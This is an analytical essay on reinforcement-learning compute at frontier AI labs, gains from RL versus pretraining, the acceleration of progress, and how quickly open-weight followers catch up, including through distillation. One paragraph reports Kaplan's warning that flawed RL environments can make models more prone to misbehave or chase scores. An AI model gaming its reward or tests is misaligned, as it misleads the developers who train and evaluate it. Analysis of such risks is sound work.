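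The gap looks even wider at Anthropic. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, mostly for research and development (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). In the third quarter alone, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure (Josh You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). DeepSeek's pretraining cost about $6 million for 3 × 10^24 FLOP. At that price, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $200 million, or about 2% of Anthropic's third-quarter spending. Several such runs, or one with a lot of inefficient RL, would still leave most of the money for other work.

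If the SemiAnalysis estimate of 55% for post-training and RL applied to Anthropic's third quarter, the company would have spent more than $5 billion on them. This figure is rough because the estimate covers Anthropic and OpenAI together, but it suggests that a very large RL budget is mostly spent on finding out, through experiments, what to train on and how.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his December article. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL need so much of it.

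### Epoch AI's forecast of slower growth

In May 2025, Epoch AI expected RL compute to catch up with the largest training runs, perhaps within a year, if it kept growing tenfold every few months. Growth in RL compute would then slow to about fourfold a year.

RL compute did catch up with pretraining compute, and at xAI it may have done so sooner than Epoch AI expected. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months from the estimated 6 × 10^23 FLOP for R1, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in 7 to 11 months, or in 12 to 20 months from R1-Zero's much lower figure. xAI's chart suggested that its RL compute matched its pretraining compute only six months after DeepSeek released R1.

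Growth in RL compute has probably slowed since then, at least at companies where RL already takes about half the compute, because a large increase now requires more total compute. You's analysis finds that total compute spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, close to Epoch AI's forecast. These figures are in dollars and include the cost of serving customers, so RL compute may have grown at a different rate.

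Individual training runs do not seem to have grown as steadily. Epoch AI put the largest runs above 10^26 FLOP in May 2025. At fourfold annual growth, they would have reached about 9 × 10^26 by December 2026, but most Claude models from 2026 stayed below 10^26. The comparison is imperfect because most models in a product line are smaller than the largest one.

Epoch AI also thought that progress in reasoning models might slow once growth in RL compute slowed. There is no sign of that so far, and Anthropic's progress has sped up. The forecast allowed for this, because better data and algorithms might have caused more of the earlier progress than compute did.

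### Gains with the same pretraining

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses (lower is better) of many of their models. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on RL. If two models have the same loss but different scores, the difference must come from something other than better pretraining.

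The scores in the table use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心 reports both sets of figures. The two companies measured loss on different text, so their losses are not comparable.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
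| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits RL with much of this gain. Anthropic gained more than 10 points across three Sonnet models at the same loss, and most of that gain came with Sonnet 3.7, the company's first reasoning model. Some of these gains come from longer answers.

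GPT-4.5 allows a crude comparison between the gains from pretraining and RL. If it used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4o, that increase added 10 points, while the tenfold increase in RL from o1 to o3 added 6.5. The earlier rule for dividing a budget would then give RL 6.5 / 16.5, or 39%, compared with the 25% that Ord's estimate implies. The 39% figure could easily be wrong, because it rests on one pair of models for each stage. GPT-4.5 also had no reasoning training to make use of its better base, and o3 improved in other ways besides having more RL.

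OpenAI's loss figures also have weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the company had little held-out text for the test and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Mowshowitz still concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 was almost entirely in post-training and reasoning. Pretraining began to improve markedly again with GPT-5.3.

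Whether RL could keep adding this much without better base models is uncertain. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. The chess experiments suggest that better pretraining would at least make further RL more productive.

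Heavy RL can also do harm. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and Kaplan warns that a flawed reward in one of them can make a model more prone to misbehave or chase scores. He links some recent incidents to faulty environments. The cost of a large RL programme therefore includes finding and fixing such flaws, which buying more rollouts does not do.

### When progress sped up

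Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. The length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on RL.

The timing is only approximate. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, five months after Epoch AI's turning point. A turning point fitted to so few models can easily be off by several months, and METR's date agrees better with an effect of RL. The size of the acceleration also depends on the measure, as the difference between 90% and 40% shows.

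In a November 2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) looked at each company separately and found that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not rise until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Anthropic then moved ahead, because it had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either acceleration.

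Many people credit AI coding agents with Anthropic's acceleration, but nobody explained OpenAI's that way, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. nostalgebraist asks why the two should have different causes. Each company seems to have doubled its pace of improvement once, which would make sense if Anthropic scaled up reasoning RL later than OpenAI. If reasoning RL had doubled the pace in 2024 and AI assistance had doubled it again in 2025, one might expect a company to be improving four times as fast as before.

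Claude 3.7 Sonnet complicates this explanation. Anthropic released it in February 2025, and the jump in its score at an unchanged loss suggests that the company was already benefiting from reasoning RL. The explanation therefore holds only if Anthropic increased RL again later that year, by enough to change the trend. Amodei's remarks about companies rapidly increasing RL spending make that plausible, but they do not show when Anthropic increased its own.

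### The case for AI assistance

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the results, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's capability scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

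METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It partly agrees with nostalgebraist about how the acceleration began, because it thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That counts against the simplest RL explanation, in which Anthropic sped up because its training runs started to grow faster. Anthropic could still have sped up by shifting compute from pretraining to RL within the same total, or by using better RL tasks.

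Comparisons with other developers give mixed evidence. If coding agents caused the acceleration, companies with similar agents should have sped up too. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, but the drop could also be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026. More RL on the finished base model cannot explain this, but AI-assisted research, larger models or better data might. OpenAI's capability scores have not accelerated nearly as much, according to 机器之心, so the relation between loss and capability is not fixed.

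A larger base model could also explain part of Anthropic's gain. Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had a loss of 0.250, well below the 0.279 of the earlier Sonnets. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the data quite well. METR rejects a jump alone as the explanation.

### Why the causes remain entangled

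Pretraining losses can separate gains due to better pretraining from other gains, but they cannot split those other gains among their causes. Fable 5, from June 2026, had a loss of 0.250, and Fable 5.1, from August, had a loss of 0.248. The capability score rose 4.7 points, from 169.9 to 174.6. By dprkay's reading, the trend in METR's data is about 29 points a year, or 4.8 points in two months. Almost all of the expected gain therefore came with hardly any improvement in pretraining loss.

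Those 4.7 points could have come from more RL compute, a better recipe, better training tasks or longer answers, and AI assistance could have contributed to any of these. If coding agents build 1,000 new environments and the developer then spends heavily on RL in them, the environments and the compute would each achieve less without the other, so there is no natural way to divide the gain between them. RL also makes the next generation of agents better at building environments.

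The two explanations imply different futures, because a speed-up from moving compute into RL should fade once RL takes most of the budget, whereas AI assistance could keep increasing as the models improve. But both predict rapid progress in the period the data cover, when a company is scaling up RL and its agents are getting better.

To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how much RL compute each model received and when its developer changed the training tasks. They would also need runs from the same base model with different amounts of RL, with and without the tasks that AI helped build. METR saw internal data on training compute and algorithmic progress, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several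 plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

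## Whether a larger RL budget buys a lasting lead

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI spent even more. How much a developer gains from having ten times a rival's RL compute depends on the shape of the RL curve and where the two developers are on it. How long the resulting lead lasts depends on how cheaply the poorer developer can copy the richer one.

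### A leader with ten times the compute

Suppose a leader and a follower use the same recipe, base model and tasks, and the leader has ten times the RL compute. If x is the follower's compute divided by the midpoint C_mid, the S-shaped curve gives a lead of

(10x)^B / (1 + (10x)^B) − x^B / (1 + x^B)

as a share of the total gain that RL can add.

| Follower's compute | Leader's compute | Lead, B = 2 | Lead, B = 1 |
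|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × C_mid | 1 × C_mid | 49% | 41% |
| 0.3 × C_mid | 3 × C_mid | 82% | 52% |
| 1 × C_mid | 10 × C_mid | 49% | 41% |
| 3 × C_mid | 30 × C_mid | 10% | 22% |
| 10 × C_mid | 100 × C_mid | 1% | 8% |

With a B of 2, a follower at 0.3 times the midpoint has made 8% of the reachable gain, and a leader with ten times the follower's budget has made 90%, so the lead is 82% of the reachable gain. If both then multiply their budgets by ten, the follower reaches 90% and the leader 99.9%, and the lead falls to 10%. On a log-linear curve, the lead would stay the same until the leader's pass rate came close to 100%. At the slope that Ord estimates, where a gain of 60 points takes four tenfold increases, that lead would be about 15 percentage points.

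In this model, the follower reaches the leader's present level once its compute has grown tenfold. If its compute grows fourfold a year, that takes 20 months, whether the lead is 82% or 1% of the gain.

A leader whose curve has flattened has good reason to change the set-up. Suppose the old set-up takes a model from 20% to at most 60%, with a B of 2. The follower's compute is three times the midpoint, and the leader has ten times as much as the follower. The follower scores 56% and the leader 60%. The leader then moves to harder tasks, longer answers and a stronger base model, which raise the ceiling to 80% but take ten times as much compute to get halfway. On the same budget, the leader now scores 74%. The follower would score only 25% if it made the same change, so it does better to keep the old set-up, even though it is now 18 points behind instead of 4. The trade-off was milder in the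 ScaleRL experiments, where longer answers raised the ceiling but increased the compute needed to reach the midpoint.

Once its budget has grown tenfold, the follower can make the change too and score 74%. By then, the leader may have moved on to a third set-up. The follower reaches each of the leader's earlier scores but never catches up as long as the leader keeps finding better tasks and base models. If the leader stops finding them, its lead shrinks back to a few points.

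### Small leads on long tasks

Even a lead of less than one point can matter when a task has many steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a task of n steps succeeds with probability p^n.

| Steps | 99% per step | 99.5% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
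| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 37% |

Cutting a model's error rate per step to a tenth lets it complete tasks about ten times as long with the same success rate. A model that is 99% reliable on each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% reliable has an even chance of completing 693.

Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% could take about 2,000 times as much RL compute, because it multiplies the odds of success by ten, and on the o1 curve each tenfold increase in RL compute only doubles them. A leader with ten times the follower's compute would succeed on about 99.5% of steps when the follower succeeds on 99%. On a task of 100 steps, the leader would still have a 61% success rate against the follower's 37%. These estimates are a long extrapolation, since OpenAI's curve ran from pass rates of one third to two thirds.

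The formula also assumes that a single mistake ruins the task. An agent that notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes raises its effective reliability per step from 99% to 99.9% without making fewer mistakes.

Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, offers some evidence of the effect. Amazon (2026) tested it on public benchmarks and on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of training. The table compares Ergo with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and with two closed models from Anthropic.

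| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public, coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (public, professional work) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 76.4 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own, coding) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (public, coding) | 31.5 | 29.3 | 62.3 | 69.9 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

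Ergo is slightly ahead of Opus 5.5 on two of the public tests, yet it completes only a third as many of the very long tasks. Failures compound over a long task, which could account for much of the drop. If one very long task were like three or four AI SWE tasks in a row, a model's success rate on it would be its AI SWE score raised to a power of about 3.5. That gives 23% for Ergo, 15% for Kimi and 57% for Opus 5.5, all close to their actual scores. For Fable 5.2 it gives 43%, far below the 72.6% that Amazon measured. Fable 5.2 is evidently better at long work than its scores on shorter tasks suggest, perhaps because it recovers from more of its mistakes.

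### Tasks already within reach

A better model adds little where a cheaper one already succeeds. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are capable enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

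For tasks between the routine and the very long, the choice of model depends on how much a failure costs. Ergo solves 65% of Amazon's AI SWE tasks and Opus 5.5 solves 85%. Ergo costs an average of $1.41 per task, a tenth as much as Opus 5.5 according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), so Opus 5.5 must cost about $14. That comes to about $2.20 per solved task for Ergo and $16.50 for Opus 5.5.

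The Rundown AI advises teams to include retries and human review in the comparison. If finding and fixing each failure costs F dollars, a task costs 1.41 + 0.35F dollars with Ergo and 14.10 + 0.15F dollars with Opus 5.5. The two are equal when F is about $63. Ergo is cheaper if an automatic test catches the failures, and Opus 5.5 is cheaper if each failure takes a well-paid engineer an hour. A leader can therefore charge ten times as much for a 20-point lead, but only to customers for whom failures are expensive to fix.

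### How followers save compute

Lambert wrote in Interconnects that leading labs can quickly open up sizeable gaps, but that the information tends to get out and others reproduce it. One example is PipelineRL, the continuous generation method in the ScaleRL recipe. Lambert says it produces rollouts at least four times as fast as standard set-ups, so a follower that adopts it can make up much of a tenfold compute disadvantage without buying more chips.

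Methods also spread from Chinese companies to American ones. In 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi published a recipe that trains a separate specialist model for each subject and then distils them into one model. Lambert says that DeepSeek and Nvidia have adopted it and that OpenAI uses it for its latest GPT models.

A follower can also avoid the cost of pretraining by starting from an open-weight model. Amazon's licence lets others modify and fine-tune Ergo for free, although a company with revenue above $20 million in any 12 months needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to the model. The follower's starting point is then only as good as the best model others have released.

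Followers can also save on experiments. Final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so a follower with a tenth of OpenAI's budget could in theory match those runs if it needed no experiments. In practice the saving looks much smaller. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute and 15 times as much on final runs. It spent 23 times as much as Z.ai on research compute and 18 times as much on final runs. MiniMax's numbers fit the idea that followers can skip exploration, but Z.ai's give it little support, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

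The most disputed way for a follower to save compute is distillation, which lets it skip much of the leader's search for solutions. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. That is about two and a half times the number of rollouts in R1-Zero's RL run, though an exchange may be only one step of a longer task. A follower that sees only a closed model's text can't use Thinking Machines' token-by-token scoring, which requires the teacher's probabilities, so it has to imitate the text instead.

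Nobody outside these companies knows how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Lambert (2026) and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI discuss whether distillation explains the gap between Chinese and American models, and Lambert's introduction stresses how uncertain both are about where AI is heading. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own compute, talent and data from what they get from the United States, which includes distillation, smuggled chips and purchased RL environments. They think distillation plausibly has a significant influence and deserves particular attention because it is relatively fixable.

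Defences against distillation may now be testing how much followers depend on it. *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026) links to posts by Anthropic in October and OpenAI in November about how they defend their models. If the defences work and the followers then fall further behind, distillation was probably important. If the defences work but the lag stays the same, the followers must have had other ways to keep up.

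Epoch AI estimates that the price of any fixed level of ability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year, however that ability was achieved. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Smaller models had caught up with larger ones, models had learned to reason more briefly, and chips and the software that runs models had improved. At a tenfold drop per year, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

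Epoch AI cautions that the decline in price could slow, because models below a certain size may never become good general agents, however well their developers distil them. It also warns that distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks, which may make the decline look faster than it is for real work. The falling price benefits leaders as well as followers, but it limits how long a leader can charge a high price for an ability that once took an expensive RL run.

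### What holds followers back

Followers mostly start RL from weaker base models. By Epoch AI's estimates, the open-weight models DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 each took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, while GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10^25, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. In the chess experiments, models with less pretraining also gained less from each tenfold increase in RL compute, so a follower with too little pretraining compute gains less from its RL compute.

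Building task environments is another obstacle because it takes staff and money as well as chips. Lambert warned in Interconnects that a shortage of hard problems may soon limit open research. Followers can buy some environments, but so can the sellers' other customers.

Large RL runs also need resources that small experiments don't reveal, such as those for long rollouts, graders and monitoring. Lambert cites an OpenAI estimate that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored. In November 2026, he described complete frontier post-training as "rapidly becoming less accessible" because of the resources it requires, and compared it to pretraining at the beginning of 2023. He thinks the problem can be solved with enough funding and commitment. He is warning about the whole process at the frontier, so followers with small budgets could still do well by copying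 parts of it.

The compute gap is probably still growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total tripled each year. If a leader keeps growing fourfold a year and a follower threefold, a tenfold gap becomes 24-fold after three years. The follower would then need almost three years to reach the compute the leader already has at that point, compared with about two at the start.

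Leading AI companies can't keep growing their compute faster than the world total for long. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two leading companies that start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total would hold about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as chip production.

Heavily distilled models also seem to be more brittle, according to Epoch AI, which is a problem for followers that depend on distillation. Cheng and colleagues saw losses outside maths after imitation training, which fits this pattern. A follower can look close to the leader on the subjects it has copied but be much further behind on work that no benchmark covers.

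### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually express the lag in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as the open model. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Fable 5.2, was already at 368. Older open models had similar lags when they came out, of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

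The table sets these figures beside results from AISI and from several studies listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Measure | Published | Open-weight models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | Best available, on average | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | May 2026 | Best available since January, on average | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
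| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | Best available | 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | December 2026 | Ergo | 6 months |

AISI's two results fit the idea that small differences compound. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

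The figures probably understate the followers' lag somewhat, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. An online analysis of 17 benchmarks found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Developers of closed models may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not yet released.

A lag of a few months can correspond to a large difference in ability if frontier models have just improved sharply. The open models in the May 2026 comparison were four months behind on average, or 8 index points. According to Epoch AI, 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

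These measurements all cover a model's entire development, including pretraining, data and distillation, so none isolates the value of RL compute. Grok 4 is the closest to a test of that value, because xAI used about as much compute for its RL as for its pretraining. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4's training took 5 × 10^26 FLOP in total, and the model scored 147.4 in July 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 that December, and Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026 with about one eighty-sixth of Grok 4's training compute. The margins of error are several points wide, but xAI's run seems to have given it a lead of about half a year over rivals with much less compute. xAI did not stay ahead of its well-funded rivals for that long, since GPT-5 scored 150.0 a month after Grok 4. xAI's tasks and recipe may have been too weak to make good use of the compute.

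The short lags also give a rough idea of how much less compute followers need. If only compute mattered, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 20 months behind at fourfold annual growth. A lag of three to seven months corresponds to having only 1.4 to 2.2 times less compute. For this follower to lag by that little, copying, distillation and other ways of reducing compute would have to make up the remaining factor of about 4.5 to 7. The true factor may be smaller, because better methods also advance the frontier and followers benefit from them.

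### A delay or a permanent gap

You can't tell from the gap on a single date whether a follower will reach the leader's level in five months or never. The record so far suggests that followers catch up after a delay. Open-weight models have repeatedly matched the scores of closed models from earlier in the same year, even on very long tasks. On Amazon's long-task test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 7.3, and by December Ergo had nearly tripled that score.

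The lag shows no clear trend. Epoch AI measured a lag in general capability of three months in 2025 and four in 2026. AISI found that the lag in hacking was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, then narrowed to between 4 and 7. This roughly fits the model with a rising ceiling, in which the leader opens a new gap before the previous one closes.

These measurements include only levels that followers have already reached, however, so they can't show whether followers will reach higher ones. No open-weight model in Amazon's comparison comes close to Fable 5.2's score of 72.6 on very long tasks. If followers were never going to reach that score, the first sign would be a lag that kept growing. AISI likewise warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

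A follower can also match the leader's benchmark score well before it matches the leader's usefulness. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark is a product of its time, and that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, although it was only 130 days behind by Raschka's measure. They think the followers of 2026 are different because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue.

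For a company that sells access to the best model, a lead of a few months can be enough. At $65 billion a year, three months of revenue is about $16 billion, compared with the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. But only part of that revenue depends on being ahead, and the company has to keep building new leads as rivals catch up. The chief executive of Kong, a software company, told Axios that use of open-weight models had surged within a quarter because the flagship models were too expensive. If customers keep leaving as soon as a cheaper model can do their work, each new lead would be worth less than the last.

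A delay before rivals catch up may be worth more to a developer that uses its best model for its own research. If AI assistance is already speeding up Anthropic's progress, as METR believes, a lead of a few months could help Anthropic gain its next lead. The lead would then tend to grow, unless followers got the same help from models a few months older.

Users whose needs stay fixed lose little by waiting for an open model. If the best closed model could do a team's tasks in June, an open one may be able to do them by December, for much less money and on the team's own computers.

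A delay improves security only if defenders use it. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar model without safeguards. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't take them back. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 can already turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users receive the update, for about $1,000 each. A government that wants to keep such abilities from certain groups permanently would need a permanent gap, and no RL budget so far has been shown to produce one.
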